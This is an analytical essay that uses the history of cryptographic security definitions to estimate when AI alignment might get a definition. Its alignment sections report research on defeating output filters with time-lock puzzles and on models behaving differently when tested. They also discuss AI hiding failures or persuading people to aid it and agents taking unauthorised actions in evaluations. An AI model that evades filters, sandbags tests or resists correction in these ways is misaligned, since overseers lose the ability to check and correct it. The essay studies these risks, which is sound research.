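Authenticated encryption best supports the view that definitions come late when nobody sees that one is missing. Garbled circuits, the subject of Bellare, Hoang and Rogaway's *The Garbling Papers*, also support it. Key exchange fits only partly, because there were hundreds of papers on the problem by 1993, though few theorists had worked on it. Multiparty computation contradicts it. Yao saw the need for a definition at once and wrote one in his first paper on the subject, but a satisfactory one took eight more years.

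This explanation risks being circular, since the main evidence that nobody noticed a need is often that the definition came late. One way around this is to ask whether cryptographers also define popular goals of doubtful value. Bellare and Rogaway's 1993 paper dealt mostly with entity authentication, in which two parties each confirm that they have just spoken to the other, because that was the better-known problem. Rogaway later called this goal "nearly pointless", with exceptions such as smartcards, since knowing that Bob was there a moment ago doesn't help Alice continue the conversation. In this case at least, popularity influenced what cryptographers defined first more than usefulness did.

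Very few people wrote these early definitions. For each of the six primitives, Goldwasser, Micali or Rogaway helped write at least one of the earliest, and Rogaway credits Micali, his former advisor, with most of what he understands about definitions. When so few people write definitions, a goal can go undefined for a long time simply because none of them has looked at it.

### Whether there was a definition to copy

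Key exchange and authenticated encryption had the most earlier definitions to copy from. Canetti and Krawczyk identify the indistinguishability approach, which came from encryption, as a main ingredient of the 1993 definition of key exchange. Rogaway traces the definition of authenticated encryption back through those of message tags and shared-key encryption to those of public-key encryption and signatures. Yet these two primitives have the longest gaps. Encryption and zero-knowledge proofs had the least to copy, but the gap was five years for encryption and there was none for zero-knowledge proofs. This suggests that copying did not save much time.

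Multiparty computation gives this explanation some support. The ideal-process definition needs a simulator, an idea that Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff published in 1985, three years after Yao's first attempt. The general definitions followed five years later. Having a model to copy can make a definition easier to write, but researchers still have to decide to write one.

### Whether a practice already existed

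Key exchange and authenticated encryption are also the only two primitives that the public was using before anyone had defined their security. Each took 17 years to define, while the other four took between zero and eight. No other explanation separates the long gaps from the short ones as well.

Part of the pattern, however, is expected simply because the longer a definition takes, the more likely it is that deployment comes first. Signatures reached the market 12 years after their first scheme, so if their definition had taken 17 years, they would be in the practice-first group too. Kerberos's public release in 1989 also can't explain why nobody had defined key exchange in the previous 13 years. Only authenticated encryption reached the public early enough, six years after its first scheme, for deployment to be a plausible cause of most of the delay.

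The rift Rogaway describes between theorists and practitioners may explain why an existing practice would slow a definition down. The theorists' early definitions let keys grow without limit, but a block cipher normally comes in one or a few fixed sizes, so those definitions were a poor fit for the tools that practitioners built from block ciphers. Rogaway has an interest in this account because he promoted the rival style of definition, but it correctly predicts that the definitions for authenticated encryption and symmetric encryption came late.

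### Before and after 1982

The gaps did not shrink after Goldwasser and Micali showed in 1982 how to define security. The three primitives whose first schemes date from 1976 and 1977 took 5, 7 and 17 years to get a definition. The three whose first schemes date from 1982 or later took 8, 0 and 17 years.

The growth of the field didn't obviously shorten the gaps either. Rivest recalls that he, David Chaum and others founded the International Association for Cryptologic Research in 1982, and he puts its membership at about 1,600. Even so, authenticated encryption had no security definition until 2000.

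Shoup divides the history of public-key encryption into "wild years" until the mid-1980s, "rigorous years" until the early 1990s and "practical years" after that. Other primitives went through these stages later. When researchers first defined security for key exchange, public-key encryption was already entering its practical years and authenticated encryption was still in its wild years.

### Three further cases

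| Case | Starting event | First rigorous definition | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudorandom generators | Shamir's generator, 1981 | 1982 | 1 |
| Block ciphers | DES, 1976 | 1985 | 9 |
| Password-based key exchange | Encrypted Key Exchange, 1992 | 2000 | 8 |

Adding these three to the six primitives changes the median gap between first scheme and first definition only from 7.5 to 8 years.

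Programmers had used arithmetic formulas to imitate randomness since the 1940s, but mostly for simulations, where nobody is trying to predict the next number. Shamir published a generator meant to withstand an adversary in 1981, and Blum, Micali and Yao published their definition a year later. The short gap didn't protect users, because later designers could ignore the definition. In 1987 Rivest designed RC4, which stretches a key into a stream of bytes meant to look random. SSL, Kerberos and early WiFi encryption all used it.

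RC4 keeps a shuffled list S of the numbers 0 to 255, and two pointers, i and j, that start at 0. For each byte, it adds 1 to i, adds S[i] to j, swaps S[i] with S[j] and outputs S[S[i] + S[j]], keeping only remainders after division by 256. Suppose S[2] is 0 and S[1] is some number x other than 2:

1. For the first byte, i becomes 1 and j becomes x. The swap puts the number x in position x.
2. For the second byte, i becomes 2. Since S[2] is 0, j stays at x.
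3. The swap puts x in position 2 and 0 in position x. The output is S[x + 0], which is 0.

About one key in 256 leads to this, and zeros also turn up by chance with other keys, so the second byte is 0 about twice as often as it should be. A distinguisher that outputs 1 whenever it sees a 0 there has an advantage of about 1/128 − 1/256 = 1/256 from a single string. A few thousand strings are enough to tell RC4's output from random almost with certainty. Itsik Mantin and Shamir published this flaw in 2001, 19 years after the publication of the definition that RC4 fails to meet.

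Block ciphers, too, were widely used for years before they had a simple definition of security. Michael Luby and Rackoff presented one in 1985 and published it in full in 1988. Their definition covers families of ciphers with ever larger blocks, so it doesn't apply directly to DES. Bellare, Kilian and Rogaway adapted it to real ciphers in 1994, 18 years after DES. The definition lets the adversary ask for the encryption of any block, which is more than most real attackers can do. Rogaway defends this because AES seems to meet the definition, simple constructions can rely on it, and weaker definitions have not proved useful for designing new constructions.

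Password-based key exchange lets two parties who share only a password agree on a strong key. Steven Bellovin and Michael Merritt proposed the first well-known protocol in 1992. An attacker can always guess a password and try to log in with it, so no protocol can keep the attacker's advantage negligible. The definition that Bellare, Pointcheval and Rogaway published in 2000 therefore allows an advantage of about q/N, plus a negligible amount, where N is the number of equally likely passwords and q is the number of sessions the attacker interferes in. With four-digit PINs and 20 attempts, that is 20/10,000, or 0.002. A protocol fails the definition if an attacker can record one session and then test all 10,000 PINs offline. Bellare and his colleagues built the definition from the 1993 model of key exchange, but they did so seven years later, which is more evidence that having an earlier model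 to copy isn't enough to produce a definition quickly.

### Obfuscation and an impossible definition

Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it still does the same job but nobody can understand how. Diffie and Hellman suggested in 1976 that it could provide public-key encryption. The recipient would take a program that encrypts with a secret key, make it unintelligible and publish it. Programmers developed many informal methods, but theorists paid the problem little attention. Satoshi Hada published definitions in 2000, 24 years after the suggestion. The decisive work was *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010), whose conference version appeared in 2001.

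Ideally, an obfuscated program would be a "virtual black box", which reveals nothing that one couldn't learn by running the program. Let O(P) be the obfuscated version of a program P, and let |P| be the length of P. O(P) must compute the same function as P and be at most polynomially longer and slower. The security condition is that for every efficient adversary A there is an efficient simulator S such that, for every P,

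|Pr[A outputs 1, given O(P)] − Pr[S outputs 1, given only the ability to run P]| ≤ ε(|P|),

where ε is negligible. The simulator also knows the length of P, but it never sees the code. This is a weak requirement, since it concerns only adversaries that output a single bit.

Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can meet even this requirement for all programs. Their argument begins with two programs that share two random secret strings, α and β, each k bits long:

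- C outputs β if its input is α, and k zeros otherwise.
- D takes another program as its input, runs that program on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise.

Anyone who has obfuscated copies of both can give C to D as input and get a 1, without understanding either program. Someone who can only run C and D has no code for C to give to D, and would have to guess α. With k = 128, a billion guesses succeed with probability about 2^−98. The simulator therefore can't distinguish C from a program that always outputs zeros, but an adversary with the code can, because D almost always outputs 0 when given the all-zeros program. C and D can be combined into one program, with an extra input bit to choose between them, so a single program is enough to defeat every obfuscator. The proof for circuits, whose inputs have a fixed length, takes more work because an obfuscated C may be too long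 for D to accept.

Barak and colleagues admit that their counterexample is somewhat contrived. But they also constructed encryption schemes that are secure by the usual definitions, even though anyone can extract the key from any program that encrypts with it. Diffie and Hellman's suggestion therefore can't work for every secure scheme.

The same paper proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs C₁ and C₂ have the same length and compute the same function, no efficient adversary A should be able to tell their obfuscated versions apart:

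|Pr[A outputs 1, given O(C₁)] − Pr[A outputs 1, given O(C₂)]| ≤ ε(k),

where k is now the length of the programs. For example, one program might compute (x + 1)² and the other x² + 2x + 1. An obfuscator with unlimited time can satisfy this definition by always outputting the alphabetically first program of the right length that computes the function. The definition makes no direct promise about programs that compute different functions.

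Even so, such an efficient obfuscator hides essentially as much as any other obfuscator could. Suppose a rival method turns P into P′. Since P and P′ compute the same function, their obfuscated versions look alike once P has been padded to the length of P′. Obfuscating P directly must then hide whatever the rival method hid, because the adversary learns essentially nothing more than it would from an obfuscated version of P′.

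In 2013 Sanjam Garg and five colleagues published the first candidate for indistinguishability obfuscation of general programs. Cryptographers later broke several of the assumptions behind the early constructions. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) then gave a construction based on four assumptions about long-studied problems. The weaker definition came 12 years before the first candidate and 19 years before this construction.

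## Whether alignment belongs in the same class as cryptographic primitives

The gaps in cryptography are evidence about alignment only if the two problems are alike. Some people who know both fields think they are similar enough for alignment to learn from cryptography. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, told an alignment conference in October 2025 that public-key cryptography rests on a small number of core ideas, and that alignment might also look intractable until someone finds the right framing. Goldwasser told Quanta Magazine, in *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), that cryptography is the field "in charge of enabling us to trust a powerful technology".

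Diffie's view of cryptography is a reason for caution about comparing it with alignment. In June 2026 he told a conference in Beijing that cryptography was the most rigorously developed area of information security, according to Liu Sitong's *Turing Award winners speak at Beijing AI conference* (2026). In *The Intersection of Encryption and AI*, Schneier (2026) returns to a 2010 column in which he called cryptography "singularly ill-suited" to the main problems of network security, such as viruses and denial-of-service attacks. If alignment is more like those problems, cryptography's delays in defining security show how long a definition takes in a favourable case.

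An argument that carries the gaps over to alignment needs five premises:

1. People broadly agree on alignment's informal goal.
2. The thing to be aligned has a syntax, and failure can be stated as an event in a game.
3. Some system can meet a useful definition.
4. Failures come to light, and people can correct them before the damage is irreversible.
5. The adversary has stated limits.

### An agreed goal

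Irving's working definition of alignment is ensuring that AI systems do what humans want. He called this framing broad and noted that it doesn't specify which humans, on which subjects, or what "want" means. Goldwasser told Quanta Magazine that she doesn't know what the common phrase "aligning with human values" means, "since human values seem to be a moving target".

Cryptographers also had users who cared about different things, so they wrote definitions that cover every case. Semantic security protects every function of the message, and the signature definition counts a forged signature on any message as a break. An alignment definition might similarly require a system to carry out its user's wishes, whatever they are.

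However, encryption can protect every secret at once by revealing nothing, while an AI system that does nothing is useless. Once a system acts, it has to favour some people's interests over others'. *What is Harm?* (Young, 2025) gives the example of a medical system told to minimise harm, which must choose between treating five patients with moderate injuries and one with severe injuries.

Young also claims to prove that no specification can capture harm completely. Let H(O) be the uncertainty, in bits, about whether a situation is harmful, and let I(O;I) be the part of that uncertainty that the specification removes. The theorem is that I(O;I) is always less than H(O). But Young's proof sketch relies on the assumption that harm contains information missing from the specification, which is what the proof was supposed to show. In Young's numerical example, people's judgements of 1,000 medical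 cases contain 0.8 bits of uncertainty, and a system's predictions account for 0.4. The first figure measures how much people disagree, so the example supports only the claim that people disagree.

The premise therefore holds for the slogan but for little else. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) still treats defining a system's purpose as a research topic separate from building or verifying the system.

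### A syntax and a checkable failure

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) proposes a syntax. An AI system is a function f_θ from inputs to outputs, with parameters θ. An alignment objective A* gives each system a score between 0 and 1, and a system is aligned if its score is at least 1 − δ for some stated tolerance δ. But Agarwal leaves A* open, and everything people disagree about is inside it. If Goldwasser and Micali had defined secure encryption as encryption with a high enough security score, nobody would have learned anything from the definition.

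A single function may also be the wrong object to define, because a definition that covers only the model leaves out the environment it acts in. According to *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, argues that serious risks arise when a system has a misaligned goal, enough capability to pursue it and an environment that lets it act.

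Defining what counts as a failure is even harder. The referee in an encryption or signature game can always check whether the adversary has won, but a referee for alignment would need a test for harm. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini asked alignment researchers what mathematical function equals 1 whenever a model gives instructions for building a bomb and 0 otherwise, and said he didn't know how to write one.

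Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, raises the same difficulty in his October 2025 talk *Theory and AI Alignment*. Famous theorems show how a weak verifier can check the claims of a powerful prover it doesn't trust, but they all assume that somebody has stated the claim mathematically. When the claim is that an AI will be nice and do what we want, he says stating it mathematically may be "like, 90% of the problem".

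A game could define some narrower failures without any test for harm. Aaronson worries that a model might give the right answers only because it detects that people are testing it. A referee could toss a coin to decide whether to put the model in a test or in real use, then ask it which one it is in. The model's advantage over guessing would measure how well it could behave differently under test. A model with no advantage could still be harmful, but its test results would be more informative.

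Aaronson also describes a precise question from alignment research. Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, asked about a neural network that turns 2n bits into n numbers, where an input that makes all the outputs negative represents a catastrophe. In one case, the network's weights are random. In the other, every input makes at least one output positive, so no input is catastrophic. If a random network's outputs behave like coin tosses, a given input makes them all negative with probability 2^−n. There are 2^2n inputs, so the expected number of catastrophic inputs is about 2^n, or 1,024 when n is 10. A network with none would be a remarkable coincidence, and Christiano conjectures that there is always a short, checkable piece of evidence that such a network has none.

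Christiano first posed the question for random circuits, because random neural networks were hard to handle. Aaronson and his student John Dunbar then worked out which kinds of network the question makes sense for, which is a step towards a syntax. Aaronson doubts the conjecture but thinks researchers would learn something about reading a model's weights from either answer. An answer would still cover only a small part of what people mean by alignment.

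### A definition that some system can meet

Two recent papers use theorems to argue that certain alignment guarantees are impossible. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2025) studies filters, which are separate programs that screen a language model's inputs or outputs.

In the main theorem, the filter acts as a distinguisher. Let G be any program that can generate a great many different harmless prompts. The theorem states that there are a model M′ and a generator of harmful prompts G′, about as fast as G, such that no filter much faster than M′ can tell the two kinds of prompt apart. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are encoded messages that nobody can open without a set amount of computation, which the model has time for and the filter does not.

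The other theorems vary the setting:

- If the model shares a secret key with the malicious user, or has a public key, the result covers every polynomial-time filter and needs weaker assumptions.
- For any model M, there are a model M′ of similar speed and a standard of harm such that the outputs of M′ are harmful by that standard, but no efficient filter can tell them from the outputs of M. This holds even for filters that run for longer than the model, and it again assumes time-lock puzzles.
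- Filters that rewrite prompts also fail for some models, if there are hidden watermarks that survive the rewriting.

Gluch told Quanta Magazine that the work began by asking whether language models can be aligned from outside, without understanding how they work, and that the answer is no. The article concludes that this should hold for any filter-based system. The main theorem is narrower. It shows that some models defeat every fast filter, not that all models do. Ball and colleagues concede that the behavior of the model they construct may be contrived.

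They reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often foreshadowed real attacks, and cite the theft of over $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016. Bleichenbacher's attack is another example. But the zero-knowledge protocol that leaked a secret on its second run is a counterexample, because the leak required a prover more powerful than any real computer.

The filtering results don't cover methods that read the model's weights or change how it learns. The main theorem also doesn't apply to a filter as powerful as the model, although Ball and colleagues point out that somebody would then have to align the filter. The proofs take harm as given, and the theorem about outputs uses a standard of harm constructed only for the proof. The results therefore limit one way of enforcing alignment, but they don't show that alignment can't be defined.

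Agarwal makes the broader claim that nobody can certify alignment over an open-ended range of inputs. In her terms, a verifier is sound if it never approves a misaligned system, complete if it never rejects an aligned one, and tractable if it runs in polynomial time. She argues that a verifier can have any two of these properties but not all three.

The semantic barrier is computational. Checking even simple properties of an ordinary neural network is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no fast verifier gives the right answer for every network. For architectures that can run any program, no algorithm can give the right answer in every case, even with unlimited time. Agarwal notes that this stronger result doesn't apply to deployed language models, because they have a fixed context length and finite precision.

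The statistical barrier arises because a fast verifier can test only finitely many inputs. Agarwal assumes that for any finite set of inputs, there are an aligned and a misaligned system that behave identically on all of them. Her example is a system with a single parameter θ between 0 and 1, which outputs 1 for inputs above θ and 0 otherwise, and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, so a verifier that tests 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 can't tell them apart.

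In this example, a verifier that knows where the boundary lies can try the input 0.05 and approve the system if the output is 1. It never approves a misaligned system, and it rejects an aligned one only when θ is exactly 0.05. A verifier that can read θ makes no mistakes. The statistical barrier therefore applies to verifiers that only test a system's behaviour, not to those that examine its parameters.

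Agarwal also trained a small network that was meant to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a certain region. A standard tool certified this for up to 49% of the region but was inconclusive once the share reached 64%. She thinks this confirms the argument, but the tool works from the weights, so the statistical barrier can't explain its failure. The network was also only 95% accurate on a grid of points, so the property may not hold throughout the region.

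The semantic barrier is a more serious obstacle, but it applies to verifiers that must handle every possible system. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program sorts lists correctly, yet programmers prove that particular sorting programs do. Agarwal herself uses such a proof as an example of a real guarantee. Cryptographers don't have a procedure for judging arbitrary schemes either, and instead design a scheme and its proof together.

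Nobody knows how to do that for a large neural network, which gets its behaviour from training rather than from a designer who planned each step. This is a good reason to doubt the third premise, but it doesn't prove the premise false. Secure signatures looked impossible until 1984, though the strongest form of program obfuscation did turn out to be impossible.

### Failures that people can correct

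Cryptographers improved their definitions by studying failures, and they had plenty of time to do it. Lowe broke the Needham–Schroeder protocol 17 years after its publication, and the bug in OCB2 went unnoticed for more than a decade. A broken scheme can't stop anyone from replacing it, although some of the damage is permanent. In *美國國家安全局罕有警告*, a report by the Hong Kong news site HK01, the NSA warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted data to decrypt once they have better methods.

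Researchers can still study many failures of AI systems safely. According to *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August 2026 that AI agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions in controlled cyber evaluations, and none of these actions caused any known harm. Researchers can learn from such incidents much as cryptographers learned from broken protocols.

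The premise becomes doubtful for more capable systems. *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* reports Bengio's view that if capabilities keep growing and nobody solves alignment, there will almost certainly be AIs "smart enough to go through our defenses". Such a system might also hide its failures or prevent people from correcting them. The failures researchers find now come from systems that did not manage to hide them, so they may be a poor guide to later failures. Cryptographers reached their definitions after years of public mistakes, but alignment researchers may become unable to learn this way before they reach theirs.

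### An adversary with limits

Cryptographic definitions limit the adversary's computing time and list the requests it may make. They also rely on an imbalance that favours the defender, in which honest users do little work and an attacker would have to do an enormous amount. If the adversary is the AI model itself, the imbalance may favour the attacker. The main theorem of Ball and colleagues holds because the untrusted model can compute for longer than the filter that guards it.

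A model might also do something that isn't on anyone's list of requests. Bengio's example is a system that, without defeating any technical defence, persuades a person to do something that helps the system.

Irving described two extremes for how hard alignment might be, modelled on five possible worlds that the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo described for cryptography in 1995. In the world Irving calls Adversaria, alignment is a security problem. Training and use produce capable systems that exploit any gap between what people specified and what they meant, so a solution has to withstand the worst case. Partial solutions are dangerous there because they create false confidence.

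In Basinland, alignment is hard but nothing is working against it. Training tends to settle into one of many stable patterns of behaviour, or basins. If developers can get a system near a good basin, automated methods can move it the rest of the way. Small errors are tolerable, and several partial solutions can add up to a whole one. Irving said nobody knows which world we are in.

This contrast is a problem for the comparison with cryptography. Alignment most needs a definition like cryptography's in Adversaria, but nobody can say what the adversary's limits are there. In Basinland, engineers might make systems safe without such a definition, so the time cryptographers took to write theirs would matter less.

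Carlini argues that adversaries are worth considering even in a benign setting, because a model is unlikely to fail by accident if someone trying to make it fail cannot. However, a definition based on an adversary might also reject systems that an adversary can break but that would never have failed in ordinary use.

Even in cryptography, the limits on the adversary are partly guesses. HK01 reports that Anthropic published four papers showing that its models could in theory attack a type of lattice-based encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic and outside cryptographers said this had no practical effect on existing systems but lowered confidence in the long-term safety of such schemes. The finding weakened a belief about which problems are hard, but did not change the security definitions.

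### Differential privacy

Researchers have also tried to define privacy, robustness and fairness, which are closer to alignment because each definition has to capture a human concern. Privacy in published statistics has the longest gap between a method and its definition. In 1977 the Swedish statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that published statistics should not let anyone learn more about a person than they could have learned without the statistics. His proposal is close to semantic security, which Goldwasser and Micali defined five years later.

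Cynthia Dwork proved in 2006 that useful statistics cannot meet this goal, because readers can combine them with what they already know. Suppose a survey shows that smoking causes cancer. An insurer who knows that a certain man smokes now learns that he has a higher risk of cancer, even if he never took part in the survey.

The same year, Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith published a weaker definition, differential privacy, which compares what happens with and without one person's data. A randomised method M is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record and any set S of possible results,

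Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S].

A small ε means that no single record has much effect on the result.

A simple method for asking embarrassing survey questions shows how this works. Each person tosses a coin in secret. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone whose true answer is yes says "yes" with probability ½ + ¼ = ¾, and someone whose true answer is no says it with probability ¼. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so the method satisfies the definition with ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. The surveyor can still estimate the share of people whose true answer is yes by correcting for the coin tosses.

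Stanley Warner published a method of this type in 1965, 41 years before the definition. Dalenius's goal came 29 years before it. Both gaps are longer than any gap to a first definition among the six primitives. One likely reason is that the natural goal was unattainable, so someone had to find a weaker one that was still worth having.

Differential privacy also leaves the choice of ε to its users. The U.S. Census Bureau adopted it for the 2020 census and had to decide how much accuracy to give up for privacy, which caused a long dispute with people who rely on the data. A definition of alignment might likewise contain a number that people have to choose because it can't be derived mathematically.

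### Adversarial robustness

Researchers defined robust image recognition almost at once, but the definition was poor. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that tiny changes to an image could make a neural network misclassify it. Under the definition that became standard, which follows directly from this finding, a classifier f is robust on an image x with the correct label y if f(x + δ) = y for every change δ that alters no pixel value by more than a small amount ε.

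Small changes to an image can change a classifier's answer because they add up. Suppose a classifier gives each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image a weight of +1 or −1, and answers "cat" if the weighted total is positive. An attacker who shifts every number by 0.01 in whichever direction favours the wrong answer changes the total by about 31, although a person would hardly notice. In Carlini's example, a network labelled an image as a cat with 88% confidence and, after an invisible change, as guacamole with 99% confidence.

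Carlini told alignment researchers that his field had written more than 9,000 papers in ten years and made very limited progress. Proposed defences should have been easy to check, because the method used to train a network can also search for the changes that fool it. Yet he broke a defence from a leading security conference by changing one character of code, which cut its accuracy from 92% to 5%. Accuracy under attack rose steadily until about 2020 and then levelled off.

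He suggested that the definition may have been too demanding, since it gives the attacker full access to the model and control over every pixel. It also leaves out things a real attacker could do, such as rotating the picture or putting a sticker on the object. Thousands of papers used the definition anyway, so the number of papers that use a definition is not a reliable sign that it is the right one.

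Carlini expects alignment to be harder than his own field, which at least had the simple objective of giving an image its original label. He said he could test a defence for images in two days, but doubted that anyone could do the same for a language model. He advised alignment researchers to choose a problem that does not also require solving adversarial examples.

The gap to the first definition is zero years. But no definition has yet captured what people want from a robust system, so by that standard the case is still censored after more than 12 years. Alignment could likewise get a definition early and still lack an adequate one years later if researchers adopt the first measurable definition they find.

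### Algorithmic fairness

Researchers proposed conflicting definitions of fairness early on. After the U.S. Civil Rights Act of 1964, they tried to define when a test treats groups of people fairly. In 1968 Anne Cleary proposed that a test is biased if it consistently predicts results too high or too low for one group. By 1971 Richard Darlington had shown that several such definitions contradict each other.

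The conflict arose again in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated about 45% of black defendants as higher risk, compared with about 23% of white defendants. The company behind the program replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups.

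Both claims can be true at once. Suppose two groups have 100 people each, and 50 people in group A and 20 in group B will reoffend. A program flags 80% of the reoffenders in each group, and 80% of the people it flags in each group reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged, and will reoffend | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged, but will not reoffend | 10 | 4 |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged | 10 of 50, or 20% | 4 of 80, or 5% |

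A person who won't reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in the other group, even though the program is equally reliable for both. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, proved that conflicts like this are unavoidable unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect.

The early definitions of secure encryption turned out to be equivalent, whereas the definitions of fairness reflect different views of what people owe each other. Each fairness definition is exact and easy to check, but no proof can show which one to choose. If people disagree in the same way about what AI systems should do, researchers could produce several definitions of alignment within a few years and never settle on one.

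| Case | Starting event | Closing event | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | Warner's survey method, 1965 | First definition, 2006 | 41 |
| Differential privacy | Dalenius's goal, 1977 | First definition, 2006 | 29 |
| Adversarial robustness | Szegedy and colleagues, 2013 | Definition by small changes, 2013 | 0 |
| Adversarial robustness | Szegedy and colleagues, 2013 | Definition that captures the concern, none by 2026 | More than 12 |
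| Fairness | Civil Rights Act, 1964 | Cleary's definition, 1968 | 4 |
| Fairness | Civil Rights Act, 1964 | Accepted definition, none by 2026 | More than 62 |

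## What base rate the gaps give for alignment

Suppose that alignment belongs with the six primitives, despite the doubts about the comparison. We can then treat its gap as another sample from the same distribution as theirs, and the six known gaps give a base rate, which is an estimate based only on similar past cases. Those gaps, measured from first scheme to first definition, lasted 0, 5, 7, 8, 17 and 17 years.

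### One more draw

At most one of the seven gaps, the six past ones and alignment's, can be longer than all the others. If nothing known in advance sets any of them apart, each is equally likely to be that one. Alignment then has at most a 1/7 chance, or about 14%, of taking more than 17 years, the longest of the past gaps. The calculation doesn't estimate how much longer than that it might take.

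A related calculation gives a range for the source's median, the length that half of its gaps fall below and half exceed. Each gap has a one in two chance of exceeding the median, so all six exceed it with probability (½)^6 = 1/64, and all six fall below it with the same probability. Otherwise the median lies between the shortest gap and the longest, so the range from 0 to 17 years contains it with probability 1 − 2/64 = 31/32, or about 97%. The range from 5 to 17 years, which leaves out the shortest gap and one of the longest, contains it with probability 25/32, or about 78%.

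High confidence about the median gap doesn't justify high confidence about alignment's gap. The chance that a seventh gap falls between 0 and 17 years is only guaranteed to be at least 5/7, or 71%.

With the latest acceptance dates, five of the six gaps to an accepted definition are 16, 17, 24, 25 and 27 years, and the gap for key exchange is more than 48 years and still growing. Alignment would take more than 27 years only if its gap were one of the two longest of seven, and the chance of that is at most 2/7, or 29%. Leaving out key exchange because it is unfinished would lower that limit to 1/6, or 17%, by making the past look quicker than it was.

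Anyone who thinks the 1993 definition of key exchange shouldn't count can make the same correction to the first definitions. The upper bound on the chance that alignment takes more than 17 years then also rises from 1/7 to 2/7.

### When alignment's clock started

These figures describe alignment at the start of its wait, but it has been waiting for some time. There are at least three reasonable starting dates:

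- In 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI*. The 2026 essay *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* counts research effort from then.
- In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which turned general worries into a list of research problems.
- In January 2022 OpenAI made models trained on people's ratings of their answers the default in its service for software developers.

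Counting from 2016, alignment has gone ten years without a definition. To account for those years, we can discard every past gap of ten years or less and rank alignment among the rest. This removes encryption, signatures, zero-knowledge proofs and multiparty computation, leaving only key exchange and authenticated encryption, each with a gap of 17 years.

Alignment is then one of three cases. A definition by 2031, year 15, would make alignment the quickest of the three, so its probability is at most 1/3. The other two both had definitions by year 20, which for alignment is 2036. Alignment misses that date only if it is the slowest of the three, so the chance of a definition by then is at least 2/3. The table applies the same reasoning to each starting date.

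| Definition | Clock starts | Years waited by 2026 | Longer past gaps | Chance by 2031 | Chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2001 | 25 | 0 | 0–100% | 0–100% |
| First | 2016 | 10 | 2 | 0–33% | 67–100% |
| First | 2022 | 4 | 5 | 50–67% | 50–67% |
| Accepted | 2001 | 25 | 2 | 33–67% | 33–67% |
| Accepted | 2016 | 10 | 6 | 0–14% | 29–43% |
| Accepted | 2022 | 4 | 6 | 0–14% | 0–14% |

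If alignment's wait began in 2001, it has already lasted longer than any of the six primitives waited for a first definition, so the record can't be used to estimate what happens next. If it began in 2016, the jump in the estimated chance of a definition between 2031 and 2036 comes entirely from two waits that both happened to end in year 17. Had they ended in year 21, the chance by 2036 would be at most 33%.

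The 2022 date marks a deployment, so it is fairer to compare it with the gaps from deployment to first definition. In four of the six cases the definition came before deployment. In the other two it came later, by 4 years for key exchange and 11 for authenticated encryption. Alignment has already gone four years without a definition, and only authenticated encryption took longer. On that evidence, the chance of a definition is at most one half by 2031 and at least one half by 2036, but these bounds are too loose to be much of a forecast.

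The year 2017 might be a better match for a first scheme, since that is when Christiano and colleagues showed how to train a system on human preferences between its behaviours. Starting from 2017 gives the same probabilities as starting from 2016.

### A rule that doesn't run out of cases

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) forecasts the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. The only evidence it uses is how much research people had done and the fact that it had not yet succeeded. This method doesn't need a list of finished cases, so it can also handle a wait longer than any in the past.

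Laplace's rule of succession treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. After N years of failure, the rule gives a chance of 1/(N + 2) for the next year, as if there had also been one extra success and one extra failure. The chance of success within the next m years is m/(N + 1 + m). Counting from 2016, alignment has gone 10 years without a definition, so the rule gives a 5/16 (31%) chance of one by 2031 and a 10/21 (48%) chance by 2036.

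Davidson rejects the plain rule for AGI because it assumes a 50% chance of success in the very first year. In one of his replacements, the chance in the first year is 1/X, and the chance of success within the first X years is about one half. The formula then becomes

chance within m years = m/(X + N + m − 1).

The median gap to a first definition in cryptography was 7.5 years, so X = 8 is a fair choice. X = 20 roughly matches the median gap to acceptance.

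| Clock starts | First definition by 2031 | First definition by 2036 | Accepted definition by 2031 | Accepted definition by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 14% | 24% | 10% | 19% |
| 2016 | 23% | 37% | 15% | 26% |
| 2022 | 31% | 48% | 18% | 30% |

These estimates fall as the wait gets longer, because each year without a definition is evidence that the yearly chance is low. Counting from 2016, the formula gives a 37% chance of a first definition by 2036, while the ranking method gives at least 67%. The formula's assumption of a constant yearly chance is crude, but it is the safer method because its answer doesn't depend on what happened with two primitives in one particular year.

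### Biases in the sample

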